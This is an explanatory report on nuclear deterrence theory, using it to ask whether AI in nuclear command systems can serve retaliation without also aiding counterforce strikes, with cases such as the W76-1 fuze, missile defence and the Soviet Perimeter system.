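# Separating retaliatory and counterforce roles in military AI and nuclear command systems

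## Retaliation, counterforce and nuclear command: the basic ideas

A state's nuclear forces, with their sensors and command systems, can serve two roles. In the retaliatory role, they punish an attacker after an attack. In the counterforce role, they target an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that command them. Artificial intelligence (AI) can help with both. It can keep an order to retaliate moving through a damaged network, and it can pick out a hidden missile launcher in a satellite image. Rivals have reason not to attack a state that can always strike back, but if a state can find and destroy their missiles, they have reason to fear for those missiles and, in a bad enough crisis, to fire them early. Judging whether a government can have AI for retaliation without also acquiring AI for counterforce, or seeming to, requires some deterrence theory and an understanding of how nuclear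 command works.

### Punishment and denial

To deter someone is to keep them from acting by changing what they expect to happen if they do. *Reimagining Deterrence* (De Spiegeleire, Holynska and colleagues, 2018) quotes the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who defined deterrence as the power to dissuade by threatening a penalty or promising a reward, with or without military force.

Nuclear strategy relies mostly on threats. Deterrence by punishment is the threat that an attacker will lose more than it gains, even if the attack succeeds. Deterrence by denial is the threat that the attack will fail. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares denial to securing a car, since a thief who sees a good lock and nothing worth taking will probably try another car. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, explains that in military terms, denial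 works by disrupting the aggressor's forces and punishment by damaging what its civilians value.

Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on the threat of punishment, because no known defence would stop a large attack. In *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) define it purely in those terms, as preventing attack by ensuring that any aggressor faces unacceptable retaliation. This works only if the victim can still retaliate after being attacked. A first strike is a nuclear attack on an opponent that has not yet used its own nuclear weapons, and a second strike is the reply. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a first strike and still do unacceptable damage in return.

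### Timing and targets

"Counterforce" and "countervalue" describe what a weapon is aimed at. In the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its public handbook, counterforce targeting covers an enemy's military capabilities generally, air defences included. The debate about AI and deterrence mostly uses the word more narrowly, for aiming at nuclear weapons and their command systems, and it has that narrower meaning here. Countervalue targeting is aimed at cities, industry and other things an opponent values. (The handbook's own list runs to industries, resources and institutions that support the war effort, and leaves out cities as such.)

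Neither word settles when the weapon is fired. "Retaliatory" does settle that, and is silent about the target. Timing and target therefore vary independently:

| | Aimed at nuclear weapons and their command (counterforce) | Aimed at cities, industry and other valued things (countervalue) |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the opponent's nuclear attack (first strike)** | An attempt to disarm the opponent, or at least to thin out its forces | An attack on cities that leaves the opponent's missiles free to answer |
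| **After the opponent's nuclear attack (retaliation)** | A reply against the missiles and bombers the attacker held back | A reply against the attacker's cities, the classic form of punishment |

The lower left cell of the table is the difficult case. Suppose a state fires half its missiles and keeps the rest in their silos. If the victim responds by striking the remaining silos, it is both retaliating and carrying out a counterforce strike. It may have good reason to do so, since any missile it destroys cannot be fired at it later. But it needs accurate weapons and current knowledge of where the enemy's weapons are, and it would need the same capabilities to strike first. An adversary cannot tell from these capabilities alone whether they are meant for retaliation or a first strike.

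Launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an incoming attack but before anything lands, is hard to classify. It is retaliation if the sensors are right, but if they are wrong, it is a first strike by a government that believes it is retaliating. A government that wants to keep retaliatory and counterforce roles apart therefore has to consider more than when it fires. It might try to separate them by trigger, target, capability, system or outside evidence.

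### Why a disarming strike asks so much

Counterforce can have the modest aim of damage limitation, which means destroying or intercepting enough of an opponent's weapons to reduce the harm they can do. At the extreme, it can take the form of a disarming strike, a first strike meant to leave the opponent unable to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation.

Damage limitation is difficult. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, the US Air Force general Glenn Kent recounts a Cold War study of every means the Pentagon had for it, from offensive missiles to fallout shelters. The study concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment with a larger attack, and for less money. US policy then shifted its emphasis towards a secure second strike. Damage limitation remained an aim, however, and Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*,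 notes that US doctrine still included it as insurance against deterrence failing.

A disarming strike has a much harsher standard, because, as Loss argues, even one surviving warhead could do unacceptable damage. Some arithmetic makes the gap plain. The Department of Defense works out the chance that a weapon does its job, which it calls damage expectancy, by multiplying four probabilities:

damage expectancy = reliability × prelaunch survivability × probability to penetrate × probability of damage

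The first three together give the chance that the weapon arrives and detonates in the target area, and the last gives the chance that it then does the required damage. In an invented example of an attack on 100 silos, each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of arriving and a 90 per cent chance of destroying the silo if it does, so its damage expectancy is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. With two warheads on every silo, the chance that both fail is 0.19 × 0.19, so each silo has about a 96.4 per cent chance of destruction. On average, between three and four silos survive. The chance that none survives is 0.964 to the power of 100, or roughly 2.5 per cent.

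The strike would be a great success at limiting damage, since it would destroy more than nine tenths of the force, but about 39 times in 40 it would leave at least one missile intact. The calculation also overstates the attacker's chances, because it assumes that the attacker knows where all the missiles are and that each silo's fate is independent of the others. If the attacker doesn't know about one silo, or if all the warheads share a design fault, the strike will fail to destroy every missile, however good the other figures are.

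The retaliating side has an easier task. It needs some weapons to survive and an order to reach them. If its targets are cities and factories, they cannot move and have little protection, so it does not need very many weapons or very accurate ones. The term in the formula that matters most for this side is prelaunch survivability, the chance that a weapon survives the enemy's strike.

### How nuclear forces survive

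Survivability depends heavily on how a state bases its weapons. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos stay in one place, and an opponent can usually learn where, so they rely on these reinforced underground launchers to protect them. Mobile launchers, the vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles, have little armour and survive by moving and hiding. Ballistic missile submarines hide in the ocean. Bombers are easy targets on a known airfield, so they survive by scattering to other bases or taking off before the attack arrives.

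Loss draws on the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argue that more accurate weapons undermine hardening while better remote sensing undermines concealment. AI mostly affects concealment. The 1991 Gulf War shows how much protection hiding used to give. The US-led coalition flew about 1,500 strikes in 43 days against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, and aircrews reported destroying around eighty. The official survey after the war could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one, and concluded that most of the objects hit were decoys, tanker trucks or other things that looked like launchers on radar or infrared. The missiles were conventionally armed and in open desert, and the coalition controlled the air.

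*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes mobile launchers and submerged submarines as the most survivable parts of a second-strike force. Every nuclear-armed state has at least one of these, according to *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013), even though mobile missiles have generally been less accurate and carried less. Acton also points out that sending launchers, submarines and bombers out of their bases in a crisis can look like preparation for an attack and raise the odds of an accidental or unauthorised launch. In August 1978 the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases, and then dispersed aircraft from them, because two Soviet missile submarines had come unusually close to the East Coast.

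The United States keeps nuclear weapons in silos, on submarines and on bombers, a combination known as the triad. An attacker would have to defeat all three at about the same time, using different methods, and a breakthrough against silos would not help the attacker find submarines.

Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, define strategic stability as a condition in which rivals deter each other and neither has a rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. One part of this is first-strike stability. Analysts assess it by comparing what each side would suffer by striking first with what it would suffer by striking second, considering only the weapons and how each side has deployed them. Acton calls it necessary but not sufficient for stability in a crisis, since fear, bad advice and miscalculation can also start a war. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus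 of First-Strike Stability*, found that it depended more on the types of forces and their posture than on total numbers, so cuts alone might even weaken it.

### The five functions of nuclear command

Missiles that survive an attack can deter only if launch orders can still reach them. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, networks, people and procedures that a state uses to warn, order and restrain its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of about 250 separate systems in the US version, on the ground, in the air and in space. The US version has to work during and after an attack. It must also meet what Cortino and Murphy call the "always/never" requirement, which means that the forces must always be able to carry out a president's launch order and must never launch or detonate a weapon without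 one. These two demands are in tension because anything that makes launch more certain may also make a mistaken launch easier.

US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions. The definitions in the table follow Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general. The possible uses of AI come from *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) and, for planning, from *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025).

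| Function | What it covers | One possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces | Predicting when antennas and other equipment will need repair |
| Planning | Drawing up and revising plans for using nuclear weapons | Re-ranking targets as new intelligence comes in |
| Situation monitoring | Gathering and assessing information on forces, possible targets and world events | Merging radar and satellite data to tell a missile from space debris or reflected sunlight |
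| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation about using nuclear weapons | Modelling how an adversary might respond to a given move |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to fire, halt, destroy or disable weapons | Rerouting messages around jammed or damaged links |

Situation monitoring serves both retaliation and counterforce because it covers "possible targets" as well as threats. The same improvement can give a president better warning and planners a better target list. The functions also feed into one another. Saltini and colleagues describe a simplified chain in which a warning system detects a launch, decision-support software calculates the missile's path and likely effect, and targeting software uses both outputs to reorder its priorities. Many of the systems involved also serve non-nuclear missions, an overlap that analysts call entanglement.

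Hays sorts possible uses of AI by risk, with predicting repairs rated low. Help with targeting is rated medium, as is automatic rerouting of communications, which could accidentally cut out a key decision-maker. Launch-on-warning decisions driven by models that nobody can inspect are rated high. These ratings reflect how bad an error could be for the state using the AI. They don't cover how threatening a use looks to an adversary, who might fear a flawless targeting tool more than a mediocre one.

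### What counts as AI

The term covers systems of very different ages. In the 1950s the SAGE air-defence network used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptor aircraft, and by the 1970s US satellites could automatically detect the infrared signature of a missile plume. These systems and the Soviet retaliation system Perimeter are rule-based, meaning they apply instructions that people wrote in advance. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, observe that nuclear planners have tended to favour systems whose reasoning they can follow and verify, which suits programs that always give the same output for the same input.

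Machine learning systems instead learn patterns from examples. Image recognition matters most for counterforce because it can search far more pictures than human analysts could. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, applied it to surveillance data to detect objects faster. Machine learning can also help warn of attacks. Mishra and Reiner cite Pathfinder, a tool at the US-Canadian air defence command NORAD that combines data from more than 300 sensors into a single picture.

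The newest systems are large language models, which are general-purpose systems that work with text and increasingly with images and other software, and the agents built on them, which can plan and carry out multi-step tasks. They can affect nuclear decisions without being anywhere near a launch system. Shanahan worries that an analyst outside the nuclear enterprise could use one to help write an assessment that feeds into nuclear planning, and that the people making the decisions would never learn a model was involved.

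How far AI has already entered nuclear command depends partly on which kind of AI is meant. Mishra and Reiner count rule-based missile warning as AI, so they say AI has been part of nuclear operations for decades. Shanahan, writing in the same month of 2025, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, and he almost certainly did not mean the older programs. Saltini and colleagues disagree with Shanahan about the facts as well as the definition. They thought it highly likely that integration of the most advanced AI was under way, and pointed to work by the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. This is weak evidence, because the laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run the command system. Better evidence of intent came from General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told Congress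 in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decision-making while keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use.

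## What it would mean to separate the two roles

Separating retaliation from counterforce requires some barrier other than keeping a human in the loop. Having a human in the loop determines who decides on a launch, but a government planning a disarming strike could keep just as many people in the loop as one planning to retaliate. A government that calls a system purely retaliatory could be using any of five standards, and a system that meets one often fails another.

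### Five senses of separation

- By trigger: the system acts only after an attack. Software that stays off until sensors detect nuclear explosions on its owner's territory would qualify.
- By target: the system never aims at the opponent's nuclear forces or their command. A target list made up of refineries and steelworks would qualify.
- By capability: the system could not help to disarm the opponent even if its owner misused it.
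- By system: retaliation and counterforce run on separate data, models, networks and staff, so that people working on one cannot draw on the other.
- By outside evidence: the opponent can confirm the separation without taking anyone's word for it.

Separation by trigger or target depends on rules, which a government can break overnight. For example, according to the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), the United States targets no country from day to day and uses "open-ocean targeting" instead. This limits the harm from an accidental launch, but crews can load real targets within minutes. Capability is harder to change because it depends on hardware, and making a missile more accurate usually takes years. Separate systems fall somewhere in between, since copying a file from one office to another can end the separation. To verify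 any of these separations, an opponent has to confirm something specific, such as that a missile can't hit a silo, and some barriers leave much less to inspect than others.

### A test for capability

Capability matters most to a cautious opponent, who will plan for what a system can do and give little weight to promises about its use. It is also the sense that allows an exact test. Suppose that state A is thinking of adding a system to its forces, and that B is its opponent. Two quantities matter:

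R = the damage A can expect to do to B after absorbing B's first strike

D(n) = the chance that B can land no more than n nuclear weapons on A, if A strikes first

The new system is retaliation-only if it raises R and does not raise D(n) for any n.

D(0) is the chance of a perfect disarming strike. Using it alone would make the test too lenient. A system that cut B's likely reply from fifty warheads to ten would pass, because the chance of cutting it to zero would still be close to nil, even though B would have good reason to object. Counting the weapons B can land, rather than just those that survive on the ground, also accounts for anything that stops them on the way.

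Software that reroutes launch orders around destroyed relay stations passes the test. It raises R because more of the surviving missiles receive their orders, and it adds almost nothing to a first strike, whose orders go out over an undamaged network. Software that picks out mobile launchers in satellite images fails the test if A has weapons that can reach the launchers in time.

The result depends on the opponent. The political scientist Scott Sagan points out in his essay *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* that Russia and China have secure second-strike forces, while North Korea has a very small and highly vulnerable arsenal. The same missile might change D very little against Russia but a great deal against North Korea.

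The test also has a loophole. Suppose A has 200 accurate missiles and holds half of them back for retaliation. It then buys submarines whose missiles are only accurate enough to hit cities. The submarines pass the test, but they also replace the reserve, so A can use all 200 accurate missiles in a first strike. To close the loophole, B would have to judge A's forces as a whole and guess how large a reserve A would insist on keeping.

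### Four systems compared

The table applies the five senses to an inaccurate missile on a hidden submarine, an accurate missile on the same submarine, a satellite network whose owner says it tracks launchers only for use in retaliation, and a missile defence.

| | Inaccurate submarine missile | Accurate submarine missile | "Retaliation-only" satellites | Missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A promise only, since the missile can fire first | A promise only | Weak, since tracking must begin before any attack | Strong, since interceptors need incoming missiles to hit |
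| **Target** | Strong for silos, weak for airfields and ports | A promise only | None, since launchers are the target | Only missiles already in flight |
| **Capability** | Passes against silos and hidden forces | Fails | Fails if its owner has weapons to match | Fails if it protects cities |
| **System** | Easy, since cities do not move | Hard, since it needs current intelligence on forces | Possible, if strike planners cannot see the data | Hard, since it shares warning sensors |
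| **Outside evidence** | Fair, since flight tests give clues to accuracy | Poor, since upgrades can be invisible | Poor, since nobody outside can see who uses the data | Mixed, since interceptors are easier to count than to assess |

An inaccurate missile is the closest thing to a purely retaliatory weapon. Sagan gives the example of the Polaris missile on early US submarines, half of whose warheads would have exploded more than a mile from their targets. Such a weapon could ruin a city but would have almost no chance of destroying a silo. It still has some counterforce use, because a large warhead doesn't need to land close to destroy bombers parked on a runway or submarines in port. A submarine near the coast can also deliver one with very little warning, and that worry led the United States to disperse its bombers in 1978.

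The same submarine becomes a good counterforce weapon if it carries an accurate missile, and an observer at sea could not see the difference. The United States has done something very close to this with the W76, a warhead for its Trident submarine missiles. Around 2009 the Navy began to receive a refurbished version, the W76-1, with an improved fuze. A warhead that flies slightly too far would normally explode beyond a silo and leave it intact. The new fuze adjusts the height of the explosion so that many of these warheads go off above the silo instead. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2017, Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Theodore Postol calculated that this raised one warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo from about 50 per cent to about 86 per cent. If two warheads were aimed at each of 100 silos and none malfunctioned, the expected number of surviving silos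 would fall from 25 to about two.

The refurbishment was officially a programme to extend the warhead's working life, and the explosive yield stayed roughly the same. The new fuze makes almost no difference against cities but a large difference against silos, both in a first strike and in retaliation, so both R and D go up and the warhead fails the test. People were worried about the combination of accuracy and stealth before the fuze existed. Mother Jones (2006) reported on a model by Lieber and Press in which a US first strike destroyed Russia's entire nuclear arsenal, partly because of earlier improvements to the Navy's missiles.

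A satellite network can't be relied on to find every launcher if it starts looking only after an attack, so it has to track them in peacetime. Its owner therefore always has the locations needed for a first strike. The owner could withhold the data from strike planners until an attack occurred. This would separate the two roles by system and might restrain a general who wanted to strike first. It would do less to reassure the opponent, who can observe the satellites but can't see whether access to the data is restricted.

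Missile defence has the best trigger of the four, because an interceptor has nothing to do until somebody launches. It can still fail the capability test badly. Recall the invented attack on 100 silos, which left between three and four missiles intact on average. Now give the attacker a defence that stops each incoming missile four times in five. Against all 100 missiles it would be a failure, letting about 20 through. Against the few that survived the first strike it would do very well, and the chance that nothing at all got through would rise from 2.5 per cent to about 48 per cent. (This assumes one warhead per missile, no decoys and independent interceptions, all of which flatter the defence.)

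A defence that can protect only missile fields helps more of the owner's missiles survive an attack, but it can't shield the owner's cities from retaliation if it strikes first. Where the interceptors are placed and how large an area each can cover therefore matter more than the fact that they are defensive.

### Why US retaliation is partly counterforce

US policy deliberately rejects separation by target. In June 2013 the Obama administration announced new guidance on planning for nuclear use. According to the Pentagon's summary, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *New Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Puts Obama's Fingerprint on Nuclear Weapons Policy*, the guidance required "significant counterforce capabilities against potential adversaries" and did not rely on a countervalue or "minimum deterrence" strategy. Minimum deterrence is the idea that a state needs only a fairly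 small force, enough to do unacceptable damage in reply.

Later administrations held the same position. *An Introduction to the 2020 Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy* (Soofer and Costlow, 2022) explains that the Obama and first Trump administrations both rejected countervalue targeting and minimum deterrence because such strategies do not prepare for deterrence to fail. Neither administration was confident that it could control a nuclear war once one started, but both thought it imprudent not to try. The Biden administration's 2024 report again rejected both strategies. It justified keeping counterforce as a way to reduce adversaries' ability to use nuclear weapons against the United States and its allies, which amounts to damage limitation even though the report does not use that term.

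Under this guidance, a US president who ordered retaliation would have options for striking any nuclear forces the attacker had held back. The United States has not promised never to fire first, but it could do so without contradicting anything in these documents. A force unable to threaten silos would conflict with the guidance, which requires the ability to attack nuclear forces. Under the 2024 report, planners should also include non-nuclear weapons in nuclear plans where they can support deterrence, which makes it harder to separate the two roles by system.

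The policy may be shifting. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, previewed a new review of nuclear strategy in August 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) cites an NBC News report that the review would place less emphasis on damage limitation and more on tactical weapons, which have shorter ranges and smaller yields. Colby came close to conceding that the United States and China are vulnerable to each other. The Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) quotes him as saying that because both countries have nuclear weapons, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". Such a change would affect how many weapons the United States buys, but it would not remove the improved fuzes from the submarines,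 and Chinese planners would still have to account for them.

### The moral case and the stability case

The argument for aiming at military targets starts from law. The 2013 guidance required all nuclear plans to follow the law of armed conflict, including the principles of distinction (attacks may target combatants but never civilians as such) and proportionality (civilian harm must not be out of scale with the military gain). Sagan quotes its pledge that the United States "will not intentionally target civilian populations or civilian objects". The 2024 report kept the legal requirement. Under such rules, a missile that can't hit anything smaller than a city has no obvious lawful use.

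Sagan also argues that a threat to kill millions of civilians may look like a bluff, and that a dictator may care little about civilians but will care about the army, the regime and staying alive. Officers are also more likely to carry out an order they believe to be lawful, which an adversary may take into account. He would therefore base deterrence on threats to an opponent's military power and leadership, using conventional weapons wherever they would suffice, and would rule out attacks on civilians even as a reprisal for attacks on one's own. He concedes that counterforce targeting can make an opponent fear pre-emption and that targeting leaders can make them fear decapitation, but he accepts those risks in order to make the threat credible.

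This argument is strong against targeting cities but weaker as a case for targeting silos, because a state could threaten to retaliate against barracks, depots, naval bases and airfields while leaving the opponent's nuclear weapons alone. The reason to target those weapons is damage limitation, which has its own moral argument if it saves lives. According to the stability argument, preparing for damage limitation puts more lives at risk.

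The stability case rests partly on arms racing and partly on the pressure, in a crisis, to fire vulnerable missiles early or give more people launch authority. A state that plans to hit silos needs more warheads whenever its opponent builds more silos, while a state that plans to retaliate against cities can keep its force the same size because the number of cities does not change. The Arms Control Association says damage limitation requirements have historically been a key driver of arms racing, and notes that the Biden administration put off deciding whether to enlarge the deployed US force to match the growing number of potential targets in Russia and China. In 2013, the Arms Control Association's *Falling Short of Prague* argued that Obama's guidance continued Cold War strike planning with small adjustments, and the Federation of American Scientists treated the guidance's reaffirmation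 of counterforce as perhaps the clearest sign of this.

Some critics think choosing better targets doesn't address the main problem. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Joan Rohlfing on the Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence*, Rohlfing stresses that leaders would have only minutes to respond to a warning that might be wrong, and points to decades of accidents and near misses. A lawful target list would not give leaders more time to respond.

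The two cases conflict over what a weapon should be able to do. The inaccurate submarine missile is the most reassuring weapon of the four and the hardest to defend morally. The accurate one can spare cities, but its accuracy also lets it threaten silos. A state could partly resolve this conflict by keeping too few accurate warheads to disarm a large opponent, or by putting them on bombers that take hours to arrive, which gives the opponent time to react. Both are real limits on capability, but neither would help a country with a handful of launchers and poor radar.

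### "Mutually assured debilitation"

Another way out would be to take nuclear weapons out of deterrence altogether. The Strategist's *Imagining Deterrence Without Nuclear Weapons* (2024), published on the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), proposes that AI could make this possible. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nuclear deterrence carries a risk of annihilation, so states need an alternative to it.
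2. Cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulse weapons and conventional missiles could quickly disable the leadership, communications, logistics and main fighting systems that an enemy needs for offensive war. The threat of this would deter aggression without threatening mass death.
3. AI makes such attacks faster and more precise, for example by guiding swarms of drones to command posts and offensive forces within minutes.
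4. AI also makes retaliatory forces more likely to survive, with better warning sensors and interceptors, and with drones hidden in advance that can ride out an attack and strike back when ordered.
5. Each side can therefore cripple the other's military and neither can escape the reply, so both are deterred and neither is tempted to strike first.

The proposal uses "disarming strike" more broadly than usual, to mean a non-nuclear attack on an enemy's ability to wage offensive war. The article contrasts this with a nuclear attack on a nuclear arsenal.

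The third and fourth premises both describe benefits of AI, and each sounds plausible for one country on its own. When two opponents both have these benefits, each side's improved attack works against the other side's improved survival. Suppose a full-strength attack by either side destroys 90 per cent of the other's military, and the damage a force can do falls in proportion to its losses. If a first strike destroys only a tenth of the victim's retaliatory force, the reply destroys 81 per cent of the attacker's military. The attacker gains very little by going first, since it would have lost 90 per cent by waiting to be hit. If the first strike destroys four fifths of the retaliatory force, the reply destroys only 18 per cent. Each side would then lose 18 per cent by striking first and 90 per cent by waiting to be hit, which would make a crisis very unstable.

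Both premises can hold for both opponents, but only if they are about different things. The military machine has to be easy to find and wreck, while the retaliatory force has to be hard to find. Nuclear deterrence has the same structure, with cities in place of depots and headquarters, and submarines in place of hidden drones. The 1991 Gulf War roughly fit this pattern, as coalition aircraft did well against buildings and bridges but very badly against mobile Scud launchers.

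It is uncertain whether AI would keep things that way. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that AI may do more for deception than for detection and become a "fog of war machine". That would help the hidden drones survive, but it would also let an army hide its offensive forces, which the proposal needs to be vulnerable. The two sides may also not be equally good at AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) raises this worry about nuclear forces, and it applies at least as well here. A country that was ahead in both finding its rival's forces and hiding its own could debilitate the rival and expect little damage in return, so the debilitation would no longer be mutual.

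The proposal has a more specific weakness in its target list. The strike is supposed to destroy leadership and communications, but the hidden drones "retaliate when ordered". If the strike works, there may be nobody left to give the order and no link to carry it. Sparing the command system would fix this but would take the most valuable targets off the list. Letting the drones retaliate without an order would also fix it, but a machine would then make the decision to retaliate.

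As long as nuclear weapons exist, the same target list is also dangerous because a nuclear-armed state whose leaders and communications come under sudden attack can't easily tell that the attacker means to spare its nuclear command. The article describes paralysing the enemy "before it could even launch an attack", which an opponent would find very hard to distinguish from the start of a nuclear war. It acknowledges several other risks, including hacking, errors in autonomous systems and a lower threshold for starting wars, but doesn't discuss this one.

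### Sauer's case for conventional deterrence

Tom Sauer, a professor of international politics at the University of Antwerp, argues more carefully for a similar conclusion in *The Potentially Revolutionary Impact of Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (2024). He starts from the premise that new technology threatens retaliatory forces. Hypersonic missiles, cyberattacks and AI could help an attacker target warning systems, command systems and the weapons themselves, and even submarines may become easier to find. He expects nuclear-armed states to feel growing pressure to use their weapons before they lose them.

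Sauer considers four responses. He thinks banning the new technologies is hopeless because AI has too many civilian uses and the major powers already carry out cyberattacks. Limiting them would leave most of the danger, since a state needs few hypersonic missiles to upset the balance. States could instead give up plans for fighting and winning a nuclear war and keep only enough weapons to punish an attacker. This comes close to separation by capability, and Sauer regards it as less dangerous than present policy. But a smaller force would depend even more on submarines and mobile launchers, which AI might expose. He therefore prefers to eliminate nuclear weapons through a multilateral agreement and rely on advanced conventional missiles.

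He argues that these missiles would deter better because leaders could actually use them. In *The Ultimate Deterrent* (2025), he says that nuclear weapons are too destructive for threats to use them to be believable, that older conventional weapons were not destructive enough, and that modern ones fall in between. He cites a long line of American strategists, including the Cold War hawk Paul Nitze, who wanted precise conventional weapons to take over some nuclear tasks. He also points to South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons and aims conventional missiles at North Korea's forces and leadership.

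South Korea is an awkward example for separating the roles because some of its missiles, though non-nuclear, are for counterforce. They face North Korea's small and vulnerable nuclear arsenal, which North Korea has good reason to fear losing. In *Deemphasizing nuclear weapons in nuclear deterrence*, Seitz and Sukin (2025) argue for conventional counterforce in East Asia, partly because they think that relying too much on nuclear weapons could worsen tensions between the United States and China. Conventional counterforce may make the United States less likely to use nuclear weapons, but it does nothing to protect Chinese or North Korean missiles from attack, and a weapon that leaders feel freer to use might worry their opponents more.

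Sauer would avoid this problem by abolishing nuclear weapons, whereas the Strategist article proposes building up the conventional threat first, in the hope that disarmament follows. Abolition would leave no nuclear forces to disarm and no nuclear command to hit by mistake. But Sauer's objection to a small nuclear force also applies to his own solution. Conventional missiles need launchers too, an opponent with good AI might find them, and a country that relied on a small number of missiles would again have reason to fire early. Failure would then mean a terrible war, but probably not the end of a civilisation.

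The usual reply is that the war would be more likely to happen. Sauer quotes the British strategist Michael Quinlan, who preferred a world with nuclear weapons and no major war to one with major war and no nuclear weapons. Sauer calls this a false choice and cites the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East as evidence that nuclear weapons do not prevent major wars. Those wars count against any claim that nuclear weapons keep the peace everywhere, but they are weaker evidence about all-out war between two nuclear-armed powers, which is the case Quinlan's argument depends on. Sauer also admits that nobody knows how far nuclear deterrence has worked.

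Disarmament also raises the question of cheating. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that in a world without nuclear weapons, any serious crisis would set off a race to rebuild them, and the winner could use them without facing retaliation. Sagan counters that states with strong conventional forces could still retaliate. Those forces would first have to survive a nuclear attack, so even a disarmed world would need some kind of second-strike capability.

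## Systems built only to retaliate

Someone has to order a second strike, so an attacker may hope to prevent one by killing the leadership first. To remove that hope, a state can build a system that gives or passes on the order to retaliate when its leaders cannot. This is separation by trigger, which looks the easiest of the five senses of separation to engineer because it requires only sensors and a rule, with no changes to the missiles.

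### How Perimeter works

The Soviet Union built the best-known system of this kind, Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, and Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, give overlapping accounts of it. Put together, they describe five steps:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
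2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors watch for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they register one, the system signals the General Staff, the military's central command, and waits for a reply.
4. If no reply comes, authority to launch passes to a duty crew in a protected bunker.
5. Command rockets, which carry radio transmitters, take off and send the launch order to the surviving forces.

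The rockets are there because an attack that stops Moscow from giving orders would probably wreck the ordinary communication lines too. The United States has similarly automated the delivery of launch orders. Horowitz notes that once a person starts its Emergency Action Message system, the system sends the order to dispersed commanders by itself.

Sources disagree most about the duty crew. If its officers can refuse to launch, the Soviet leadership delegated the decision to people, which is why Schwartz and Horowitz call the system semi-autonomous. Other accounts leave the crew out. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, a War on the Rocks article by the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, describes a system that treats lost contact with the leadership as proof of an attack and then launches the command rockets. In that version a communications failure could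 start a nuclear war, whereas in the five-step version the sensors, the link to the General Staff and the crew's judgement would all have to fail together. Horowitz adds that people also disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system.

Perimeter's start date and present condition are also uncertain. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* reports that it entered service in 1985, citing a Wired article based on interviews with the former Soviet colonel Valery Yarynich. In Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, first published in 2019, Lowther and McGiffin date it to the late 1980s. They also cite Colonel General Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s and said the system had been improved and was working. Some media reports claim that it now uses AI, according to an article in War on the Rocks.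 Russian officers know more about Perimeter than anyone else, but they also have good reason to want foreigners to believe in it. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form.

There is a good argument that Perimeter made the Cold War safer. Yarynich and another Soviet source, Zheleznyakov, told Wired that its purpose was to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders (quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*). A leader who sees an ambiguous warning and fears that an incoming strike will kill everyone able to retaliate has to fire at once or risk never firing. With Perimeter switched on, the leader can wait to see whether anything lands.

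This account also explains the secrecy, since a secret system does very little to deter an enemy but can still calm the people who know about it. Perimeter became an open secret only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had ended. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) quotes the writer Eric Schlosser on the film Dr. Strangelove, in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but defeats its purpose by failing to tell the Americans.

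Perimeter easily passes the capability test, at least as these accounts describe it, because it makes Soviet retaliation more certain and does not help find or destroy American missiles.

### The case for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin base their argument for an American equivalent on what they call attack-time compression. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes and submarine missiles to about 15, and they quote a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes. In that time the warning system has to detect the attack, the president has to choose a response, and the order has to get out before the communications fail.

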